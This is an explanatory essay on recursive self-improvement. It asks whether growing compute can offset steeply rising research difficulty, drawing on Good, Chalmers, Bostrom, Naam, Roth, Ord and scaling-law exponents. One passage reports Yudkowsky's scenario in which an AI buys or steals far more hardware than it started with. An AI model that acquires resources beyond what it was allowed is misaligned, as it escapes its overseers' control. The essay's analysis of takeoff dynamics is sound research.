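# Can growing compute keep recursive self-improvement going when each gain in intelligence gets steeply harder?

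## Recursive self-improvement, compute and rising difficulty

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains keep accelerating or "quickly fizzle out". The outcome depends heavily on how much work each further gain takes. A better system does research faster, but the remaining discoveries may also be harder, and if the difficulty rises fast enough, the better system will progress more slowly than the worse one did. More computing power could offset this by allowing more AI researchers to work at once, and the amount needed depends on how steeply the difficulty rises.

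### Good's argument and its unstated premise

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than humans can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

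Taken strictly, Good's argument leads only to one better machine. An explosion requires the step to repeat, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls implicit in Good's account. Each gain must also improve research ability enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. Suppose a machine is 10% better at research than the people who designed it, and the next improvement is twice as hard as theirs was. The machine will need about 1.8 times as long as they did (2 ÷ 1.1), and if the pattern holds, its successor will need longer still. The explosion therefore depends on Good's guess that further gains near the human level would add little cost. He supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a machine with the latent intelligence of an infant Newton would cost only a small percentage more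 than the baby-level one.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's paragraph as a numbered argument. AI1 is the first machine more intelligent than any human, and it exceeds its creator, AI0, by some margin. If AI1 can build an AI2 that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This induction works only if extra intelligence always brings a proportionate extra capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers names this the proportionality thesis and calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. He needs it to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, so a ceiling far above the human level would not undermine his conclusion.

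The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not much better designers, or because of diminishing returns, which Chalmers considers "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". Whether diminishing returns lead to a plateau depends on how fast the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point (arithmetic). But if the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each a tenth divided by the number of the generation, intelligence has no ceiling. It doubles after roughly 620 generations and keeps rising, ever more slowly (arithmetic).

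Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis somewhat plausible. He argues that small differences in human ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. The comparison shows that a little more ability can matter a great deal at a given moment in a field's history. It is weaker evidence that the hundredth improvement takes as little effort as the first. Chalmers expects the most likely obstacle to be people or machines choosing not to build the next system. He also mentions that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, but he treats this as an unfavourable circumstance, separate from diminishing returns. In AI research the two are linked, because the resources a step requires depend on how hard the step is.

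Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI project can put its cognitive labour into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the open question is how much it gets back. In the case he calls the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. A system that spends an amount of work w on itself gets back only the natural logarithm of w, adds that to w, and repeats. If w starts at 1,000, the first round works out to a return of 6.908 and the second to 6.915, and later returns barely grow. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against this case. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he argued that large gains in cognition did not become exponentially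 harder. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified", and the time evolution took is at best a loose guide to what a laboratory would need.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its standard vocabulary. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

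As noted in the summary, the equation is true by definition, so it yields no predictions until O and R are specified. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) worked through two cases in which optimisation power has a fixed part, which comes from human researchers, and a part that rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the ratio of O to R settles at a constant and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall takes the second case seriously because a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for the rest. He grants that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

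Benthall also claims, too strongly, that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance. According to the summary, Bostrom sees steeply diminishing returns from raising human intelligence through diet and public health, and eventually expects them for emulated brains too. But he thinks recalcitrance will probably fall for machine intelligence around the human level, which would change the outcome. If a system's intelligence has doubled every 18 months while human effort on it stayed the same, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the system's own effort takes over, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the square of its intelligence, which in theory reaches infinity in a finite time (arithmetic).

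David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth assumptions like these are scientifically implausible. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he finds that intelligence grew more slowly than computer hardware improved over fifty years, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. Bostrom and Thorstad therefore disagree about which way R moves, which is an empirical question.

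Optimisation power reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover when a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before that, the feedback can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google's search engine. If Google made the engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvements would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. A tool that did most of the employees' work would speed up later improvements far more.

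By the laboratories' own account, AI already does a good deal of AI research under human direction. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development adds that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI has reached an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people set the priorities. In an outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected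 both results. These findings don't settle whether AI research as a whole now moves faster.

### What compute is, and why it can multiply

In AI, "compute" means computing power, both the specialised chips that companies run in data centres and the amount of calculation those chips do. AI research uses compute in three ways.

The best-known use of compute is training. To train a model, a company adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a very large set of examples and tasks, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Compute is also used for experiments before a large training run, because researchers cannot tell whether most ideas will work without testing them. They train smaller models with and without a proposed change and compare the results. The newest use is running AI researchers. Each copy of a model occupies chips for as long as it reads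 papers, writes code or plans experiments. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a laboratory that assigns more of them to AI researchers has fewer left to run the experiments those researchers plan.

The supply of human researchers grows slowly because it takes more than two decades to raise and educate one, and a laboratory that hires from its rivals adds nothing to the world's supply. Copying a trained AI model, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and the number of copies that can work at once depends on the chips available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore models the total amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it, so doubling compute at the same efficiency doubles the labour.

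This is why both Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave hardware a large role. Bostrom thought a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI buys or steals access to far more hardware than it started with, without waiting for a new chip factory. Even Benthall, who doubts the explosion, argues that a system that rewrites only its own software will eventually be limited by the speed of its machine, and will then need better hardware or better data to improve further.

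A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a project would be using very little hardware, and so have room to expand cheaply, if hardware is cheap and useful. The objection has held up, because the leading laboratories reached their present systems by spending heavily on compute. They therefore have no untouched reserve to draw on when machines become good researchers. From then on, the important factor is how fast the supply of compute grows.

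Economics offers a precedent for a growing input that makes up for rising difficulty. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so a population of constant size could not keep technology growing even exponentially. On Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because the population did, and better technology allowed that population growth. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from Jones's model, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI systems take over the research, compute could play the role that population did, and it can grow much faster than a population can.

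### The race

How recursive self-improvement goes therefore depends on how fast each gain gets harder and how fast the available research effort grows. That effort comes from compute and from intelligence, meaning here how much AI research a system produces on a fixed amount of compute. In Benthall's straight-line case, intelligence climbs at a constant pace because only rising intelligence increases the effort. If the project's compute also doubled, the pace would double (arithmetic).

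For a steeper case, suppose that the total research effort needed to reach a given level of intelligence grows as the fourth power of that level, and that compute grows fivefold every year. If reaching level 1 takes one unit of effort, reaching level 2 takes 16 units in total, or 15 more, and reaching level 4 takes 256, or another 240. The second doubling therefore takes 16 times the effort of the first, even though a fourth power is much milder than the exponential growth in effort in Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario.

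The systems doing the work are twice as intelligent during the second doubling of intelligence as during the first, which offsets a factor of two in the added difficulty. The remaining factor of eight has to come from more compute, more time, or both. If compute stayed fixed, the second doubling would take eight times as long as the first, and the third eight times as long again. The technology writer Ramez Naam has argued that steep difficulty leads to a plateau, which is a stronger claim than that each doubling takes longer. With eight times the compute, the second doubling would take no longer than the first, but the third would need eight times as much again. The question is whether compute that grows fivefold a year can meet that demand, and for how many doublings.

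## What "faster than cubic" means, and on which scale of intelligence

"Faster than cubic" can describe how steeply the total research effort behind a system rises with its intelligence, or how steeply the effort for the next fixed increment rises, say from level 10 to level 11. If the total grows with intelligence I as I^k, the increment grows roughly as I^(k−1), because the effort for a small increment is approximately proportional to the derivative of the total, k·I^(k−1). The total therefore rises faster than cubic when k is above 3, but the increment does so only when k is above 4.

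The table gives the effort for single steps and for doublings, in units that put the cost of reaching level 1 at 1 (arithmetic).

| k | From 10 to 11 | From 20 to 21 | From 10 to 20 | From 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 331 | 1,261 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| 4 | 4,641 | 34,481 | 150,000 | 2,400,000 |
| 5 | 61,051 | 884,101 | 3,100,000 | 99,200,000 |

With k = 3, the step from 20 to 21 takes nearly four times as much compute as the step from 10 to 11. With k = 4 it takes over seven times as much, and with k = 5 over fourteen times. As the steps get smaller, these factors approach 4, 8 and 16. But each doubling of intelligence takes 2^k times as much compute as the one before, which is 8, 16 or 32 times. The same factor applies to percentage gains, so a 10% improvement at level 20 takes 2^k times as much compute as it did at level 10. Two people could therefore report exponents that differ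 by one for the same history, if one measures gains in points and the other in percentages.

A total that grows as the fourth power is a borderline case, because the total grows faster than cubically but the requirement for each fixed step grows exactly cubically. The exponent k always refers to the total here.

Naam's wording fits the total too. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that argues against him, quotes his suggestion that difficulty might rise exponentially, or "'merely' with the cube or the square" of the intelligence level. Paul Baumbart, a reader who charted these cases for Naam, explained that under a square law two units of intelligence are four times as hard to develop as one, so k = 2. The essay then restates Naam's argument in terms of steps, with a fixed amount of computation producing a smaller gain at each higher level. But that is true for every k above 1, even 1.1,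 so it doesn't distinguish a mild slowdown from a severe one.

### The exponent belongs to the scale

Suppose difficulty is cubic in I, and we measure intelligence by J, the cube of I, instead. A system at I = 2 is at J = 8. It took eight units of effort on either scale, but difficulty is linear in J, because total effort equals J. More generally, measuring by I^p divides the exponent by p. Taking the logarithm has a larger effect. If total effort is I^k and B is the natural logarithm of I, then total effort is e^(kB), so difficulty that follows a power law in I is exponential in B. Changing the scale doesn't change the systems, the dates or the chips.

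This would matter little if researchers agreed on units for intelligence, as they do for length. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that they don't even agree on what to measure. François Chollet, for instance, holds that intelligence is efficiency at learning new abilities, whereas benchmarks test the abilities themselves. Ord also raises a problem that he thinks gets less attention, which is that even if everyone ranked AI systems by intelligence in the same order, the ranking would not determine how far apart they are.

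His example is chess, where Elo ratings come from a model that gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, scaled by convention so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year (arithmetic), which is exponential. So when a paper reports that chess programs improve only linearly while AI in other fields improves exponentially, the contrast may come from the choice of scale.

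Ord is interested in singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity by a finite date. On his account, this also requires the time per round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Whether growth is singular doesn't depend on which of the two scales one uses, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, and his result covers all such pairs. Whether growth is faster than exponential, however, can depend on the scale. Intelligence that rises as e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than an exponential.

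If I levels off at a finite value, so do its cube and its logarithm, and if I keeps rising without limit, so do they. The distinction between a plateau and a slowdown therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the value of k does.

Scales with a built-in maximum are an exception. Ord compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with the average time it works before making a mistake. As that time goes to infinity, the percentage only rises to 100, so a benchmark score that flattens near 100% is poor evidence that intelligence has stopped rising. Similarly, a measure that rises rapidly may only show that a system has mastered one narrow kind of task.

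### Difficulty on the measures in use

Very steep exponents come from scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its error, called the loss, is higher when the model gives less probability, on average, to the fragment that actually follows. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. The part of the loss above that floor is the reducible error.

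The usual formula is L = E + b·C^(−γ), where L is the loss, E is its floor, C is the training compute, b is a constant, and γ sets how quickly the reducible error, L − E, falls as compute grows. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) inverts the formula to get the compute needed for a given loss, C = (b/(L − E))^(1/γ). The curve is so shallow that a loss only 2 to 4% higher can correspond to a large difference in compute. If intelligence is defined as one divided by the reducible error, the inverted formula is a difficulty law with k = 1/γ.

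Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this inversion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using the constants from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 scaling study. The compute required is proportional to 1/(L − 1.69)^6.5, so k = 6.5, and halving the reducible error, L − 1.69, takes about 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about 2.8 years (arithmetic).

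Ord reached a much higher exponent, 20, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the site of the research group Forethought. He took OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and defined accuracy as one divided by the whole loss, including the floor, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times the compute. Including the floor accounts for most of the gap between 6.5 and 20. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports that fitting Chinchilla's data without a floor term gives a γ of about 0.05, which makes k about 20 for the same models that gave 6.5.

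Estimates of γ still vary widely after the floor is subtracted. The table takes its values of γ from the survey and from experiments on small models by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design it replaced. The last two columns are calculated from these values.

| Fit to the reducible error | γ | k = 1/γ | Compute needed to halve it |
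|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.154 | 6.5 | 90 times |
| GPT-4, with γ read off a published figure | 0.120 | 8.3 | 320 times |
| Modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 10.8 | 1,700 times |
| LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.067 | 14.9 | 31,000 times |
| Transformers, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 0.065 to 0.074 | 13.5 to 15.4 | 12,000 to 43,000 times |

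All of these are far above 3, but they depend on where the floor lies, which researchers have to infer from the same curve. A single exponent may also be the wrong description. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* argues for two, about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for larger ones, which would raise k from about 9 to about 31 as the runs grow (arithmetic).

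Research can also change the exponent. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a constant factor, about three each year on the estimate he cites, without changing the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same for most of the changes they tested. Reversing several improvements made to transformers since 2017 moved γ only from 0.093 to 0.089. But switching from LSTMs to transformers lowered k from about 15 to about 11. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it is uncertain how far this result extends. If it holds for larger models, that one discovery reduced the compute needed for every later improvement in prediction, and by a growing factor.

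Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Scores have risen roughly linearly, though faster since 2024, and Epoch's latest figure for the trend is 14 points a year. Meanwhile, compute has grown exponentially. The Forethought essay cites Epoch's estimates that training compute rose fourfold a year, or twelvefold after allowing for better algorithms. Each further point on the index has therefore required multiplying compute by a similar factor, which means that difficulty on this scale rises exponentially and eventually outgrows any power law.

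That grim-sounding result follows largely from how Epoch built the index. Epoch fits a curve that converts the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score, much as Elo converts the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. The index therefore behaves like a logarithm. With the logarithm undone, the same scores show exponential progress and a power law. The index is good evidence that AI has kept improving, but it can't show how steeply the difficulty rises.

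The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, gives nearly the opposite impression. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The 2025 paper also estimates how much compute OpenAI used for training and experiments between 2018 and 2025, and finds that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models. If that compute stands for research effort, the match in growth rates implies that difficulty on this scale has an exponent of about 1. The exponent would be higher if the effort also included OpenAI's growing research staff.

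Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the time horizon follows a power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

So the same few years of AI progress look like k = 6.5 or k = 20 when measured by prediction error, exponential difficulty when measured by the Capabilities Index, and k of about 1 when measured by time horizon. Ord is sceptical of time horizon as a measure of intelligence. He argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system performs the tested kinds of computer task with perfect reliability. It might still be unable to keep learning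 from experience, or might need far more examples than a person does to learn something.

### Intelligence as research ability

The scale is no longer arbitrary once intelligence again means research output on a fixed amount of compute. Doubling intelligence then means that the same chips produce twice as much research in a week, or that half the chips produce as much as before. The rate of research is intelligence multiplied by compute, which would no longer be true if intelligence were cubed or replaced by its logarithm. One can still choose the unit, but that doesn't affect k. Baumbart used almost the same definition in his charts, "ability to do A.I. R&D".

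Converting a scaling law to this scale requires knowing how much more research a model does when its prediction error falls, and nobody has measured that well. The Forethought essay puts the growth in training compute at about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On Chinchilla's exponent, each jump nearly halved the reducible error. By arithmetic, k was about 6.1 if research ability doubled with each jump, about 3 if it grew 4.1-fold, and about 1.8 if it grew tenfold. These figures cover only what more training compute achieves with the method held fixed, so they are not estimates of k for research as a whole.

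The definition also has drawbacks. It assumes that a system twice as intelligent does the same research as two copies of the weaker one. That is reasonable for fixing code or running routine experiments, but less so for coming up with ideas, since a thousand mediocre researchers may never think of something that one excellent researcher would. The definition also ignores abilities that don't help with AI research.

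Ord raises a related objection to models that track only how efficiently AI uses compute. He writes that they describe a "labour explosion", in which AI does more work but not necessarily better work. He treats these models as a lower bound, because a real project could also make its systems more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited efficiency might not be enough in fields where no program can grade the answers, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions. A system could therefore get very good at AI research but remain weak in other fields.

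### Why the cube is not a threshold

Whether an exponent k counts as steep depends on how much more research a more intelligent system does. Suppose that research output on fixed compute grows as I^a. In the earlier fourth-power example, a was 1, and each doubling of intelligence on fixed compute took eight times as long as the one before. In general, the factor is 2^(k−a), the increase in the research each doubling needs divided by the increase in research speed (arithmetic). Every doubling takes the same time when k = a, and doublings speed up when k is lower and slow down when it is higher. Changing the scale from I to I^p divides both k and a by p, so it doesn't change which side of this threshold a system is on.

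On the research-ability scale, a is 1 by definition, so the critical exponent is also 1. The critical exponent is 3 only on a scale where research output rises as the cube of intelligence. On that scale, cubic difficulty produces steady exponential growth.

The main equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the same result. In it, AI efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to C^λ·A^(1+λ−β). β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, at most 1, describes how much duplication reduces the benefit of adding researchers. Growth is faster than exponential when β is less than λ. If adding researchers causes no duplication, λ is 1, β corresponds to k, and the threshold is 1. If twice as many researchers produce only 41% more, λ is 0.5 and the threshold drops to 0.5 (arithmetic).

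The cube's prominence probably comes from computer science. The Forethought essay notes that when the resources an algorithm needs grow as a power of the problem's size, that power is rarely above 3, so a cubic law is near the upper end of what programmers expect. But such figures often describe the difficulty of solving the worst case exactly, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that real problems seldom involve the worst case or require an exact answer. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. AI researchers likewise need a better system, not the best possible one, so the theoretical difficulty of an idealised design problem tells us little about k.

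Growth changes smoothly as k passes 3. With compute fixed, each doubling of research ability takes 3.7 times as long as the last at k = 2.9, and 4.3 times as long at k = 3.1 (arithmetic).

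## What steep difficulty does when compute is fixed

With compute fixed, any difficulty exponent above 1 makes each doubling of intelligence take longer than the one before. Ramez Naam went further in two 2014 guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog, the second built around Paul Baumbart's graph, and argued that intelligence would soon stop rising. William Hertling's friendly reply, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), compares the question to the Drake equation for estimating how many alien civilisations exist, because both depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Naam's argument depends more on an assumption about what each generation inherits from the last than on the difficulty exponent, which has received most of the attention.

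### Naam's argument and Baumbart's graph

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* responds to Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that the first smarter-than-human mind would build a still smarter one in less time, and that these steps would keep shrinking to fractions of a second. Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, the computing power a dollar buys has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot exactly solve the equation that governs electrons for systems with more than a few of them. The fastest approximate methods need computation that grows as the square of the system's size. Naam supposes by analogy that the computation needed to design intelligence also grows at least quadratically.

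This is only an analogy, and there is no particular reason for AI research to have the same exponent as a chemical calculation. But Naam's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact exponent, as Baumbart's graph was meant to show.

The graph's caption, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* reproduces, contains three premises: intelligence means the ability to do AI research, a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, and creating a mind of intelligence x takes x^k units of effort. Drawing a curve also requires an assumption about how much effort each mind can put in, and the natural reading is that every generation gets the same time and resources.

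On that reading the curve is easy to reconstruct. A mind of intelligence 1 must have 2^k units of effort available, since that is the cost of the mind it creates. A mind of intelligence I does research I times as fast, so it has I × 2^k units. The best successor it can afford has an intelligence whose k-th power equals that amount, which gives

next = 2 × (current)^(1/k).

If k is 1, each generation is twice as intelligent as its maker, forever. For steeper difficulty, arithmetic gives the following sequence, starting from 1.

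| k | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.52 |

The limit is the level at which a mind can build only its equal. Setting the next generation's intelligence equal to the current one's gives a limit of 2^(k/(k−1)). With cubic difficulty (k = 3), all later generations combined add 41% to the intelligence of the machine that starts the process, and with k = 4 they add 26%.

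The reconstruction matches the figures in the updated version of Naam's post. He writes that under a square law, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. That AI could then design one only 19% more intelligent again, with the gains "topping out at an overall doubling". In the reconstruction, intelligence rises from 2 to 2.83 to 3.36 and approaches 4.

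Gwern Branwen's reply, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam's original post as saying that the AI would design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". On the graph's starting assumption, the figure should be 141%. Since 70% is 1 divided by the square root of 2, and 141% is the square root of 2, Naam seems to have divided where he should have multiplied. This turned diminishing returns into negative ones. Branwen objected that an AI could always "design" a machine 100% as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

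Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. As difficulty gets closer to linear, the formula's limit rises from 8 at k = 1.5 to 2,048 at k = 1.1 (arithmetic). Few people would describe a system that can do two thousand times as much research as its makers as a fizzle. If the difficulty of building a mind of intelligence x is e^x, the limit is about 3.15, which is higher than for cubic difficulty, because the cube rises faster than the exponential between 2 and 3 (arithmetic). Naam describes the exponential curve as the lowest on the graph, so either Baumbart plotted no cubic curve or he scaled the exponential one differently.

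Naam also notes that the curves "do not include the benefit of getting new hardware over time", nor the general speed-up from Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on each chip. But he says they do include the benefit of the AI "designing new hardware for itself", along with any speed-up this causes to Moore's law. The formula has no separate term for hardware, so this can be true only if a better chip design counts as a gain in intelligence and chips get harder to improve at the same rate as everything else. Even then, the curves leave out the money, factories and electricity needed to turn a design into more chips. So by Naam's own account, the graph doesn't apply to a world in which compute keeps growing.

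### Why the curve stops

In the cubic case, a mind of intelligence 1 has 8 units of effort available, enough to create a mind of intelligence 2. That mind has 16 units, enough to create a mind of 2.52, which in turn has about 20 and can create a mind of 2.72. A mind of 2.83 has 22.6 units, exactly the effort needed to create another mind of 2.83 from nothing, so it can't create a smarter one.

No research field works this way. The mind of 2.83 could copy itself with almost no effort, and it would also have the code, notes and experimental results that its makers produced. If it adds its 22.6 units of effort to the 22.6 that went into its own design, the total is enough for a mind of 3.56. If every generation builds on earlier work in this way, starting with the mind of 2, the next five come out at 2.88, 3.61, 4.24, 4.79 and 5.29. The first of these already exceeds Naam's limit, and after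 a hundred generations the level is about 23 and still rising (arithmetic). The ceiling disappears because research accumulates, even though difficulty is exactly as steep as before and each generation still gets the same time on the same machines.

Some research does lose its value. When AI developers moved from LSTMs to transformers, much of what they had learned about tuning LSTMs became useless. Suppose each generation inherits all earlier research except a fixed share that has gone out of date. Naam's model is the case where that share is 100%, and the ceiling rises as the share falls (arithmetic).

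| Share of past research lost in each generation | Ceiling, k = 3 | Ceiling, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.83 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.17 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 28 | 11.7 |
| None | No ceiling | No ceiling |

On fixed compute, a steady loss of even 1% is enough to cause a plateau, though a rather high one. Naam's result is therefore less fragile than it first looks, although the 100% figure is hard to defend.

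Training is where fixed compute comes closest to stopping progress. A company that trains a new model from scratch needs enough compute for the whole run, however much it used on the previous model. If longer training were the only route to more intelligence, and every run had to fit on the same chips in the same number of months, progress would stop at once. But a discovery that halves the compute needed for a run also saves compute in every later run, and a large part of AI research is the search for such discoveries.

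The ceiling also depends on how long each generation has to work. In Naam's model, doubling that time would raise the cubic ceiling from 2.83 to 4, and giving each generation eight times as long would raise it to 8 (arithmetic). More time raises the ceiling even if each generation discards everything its predecessors learned.

### When research accumulates

In his blog post *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth works out the case in which past research never goes out of date. He assumes that research proceeds at a rate proportional to the system's current intelligence, so dR/dt = I, where R is all the research done so far. He also assumes that intelligence depends only on that total, so I = f(R) for some function f. If the total difficulty of reaching intelligence I grows as I^k, f is the k-th root.

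For cubic difficulty, R = I³. When intelligence rises by a small amount, R rises by 3I² times that amount. The system supplies new research at rate I, so intelligence improves at a rate of I/(3I²) = 1/(3I). This rate falls as the system gets better, but it never reaches zero. I² grows by 2/3 per unit of time, so starting from I = 1, we get I = √(1 + 2t/3). With k = 4, the same steps give I = (1 + 3t/4)^(1/3).

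The next table lists Roth's cases, plus k = 4. In the last two columns, one unit of time is how long a system of intelligence 1 takes to do one unit of research (arithmetic).

| Total difficulty | Growth of intelligence over time | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| k = 1.5 | As the square of time | 6.5 | 27 |
| k = 2 | Linear | 18 | 198 |
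| k = 3 | As the square root of time | 149 | 15,000 |
| k = 4 | As the cube root of time | 1,332 | 1.3 million |
| Exponential (e^I) | As the logarithm of time | 2,490 | 2.7 × 10^41 |

None of these systems ever stops improving. In Roth's simulation of the exponential case, intelligence had not reached 17 after a million steps. He remarks that reaching 30 would take an unimaginably long time, which is about 370 billion steps (arithmetic). Reaching any level up to 10 takes less than twice as long under exponential difficulty as under fourth-power difficulty, but reaching level 100 takes far longer. This is a reason not to infer the long-run law from a short stretch of progress.

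Benthall's straight-line growth belongs in this table at k = 2. He made the difficulty of the next small gain rise in proportion to intelligence, so the total difficulty rises with its square. Ed Felten got nearly the same result in a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. He assumed that a machine's skill at improving machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, by analogy with chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought linear growth in Elo ratings. Intelligence then grows as T log T over a time T, slightly faster than a straight line. This assumption is less severe than Roth's, though both use a logarithm, because Roth's applies to the total research done and Felten's to the speed of improvement. In terms of total effort, Felten's diminishing returns are a little milder than a square law (arithmetic).

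Roth concludes that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns. One of his readers objected that linear returns are not the most optimistic case, because tricks that each make a system 10% more efficient are more natural in theory, and more common in practice, than tricks that each add one fixed unit. Roth granted that he hadn't thought of this. If each trick multiplies efficiency and tricks do not get harder to find, growth is faster than exponential even on fixed compute. Roth quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI starts at forty breakthroughs a year and each makes it 10% faster, which works out to infinitely many breakthroughs in about a hundred days. Roth's post argues well for what follows if difficulty rises steeply, but gives less support for the assumption that it does.

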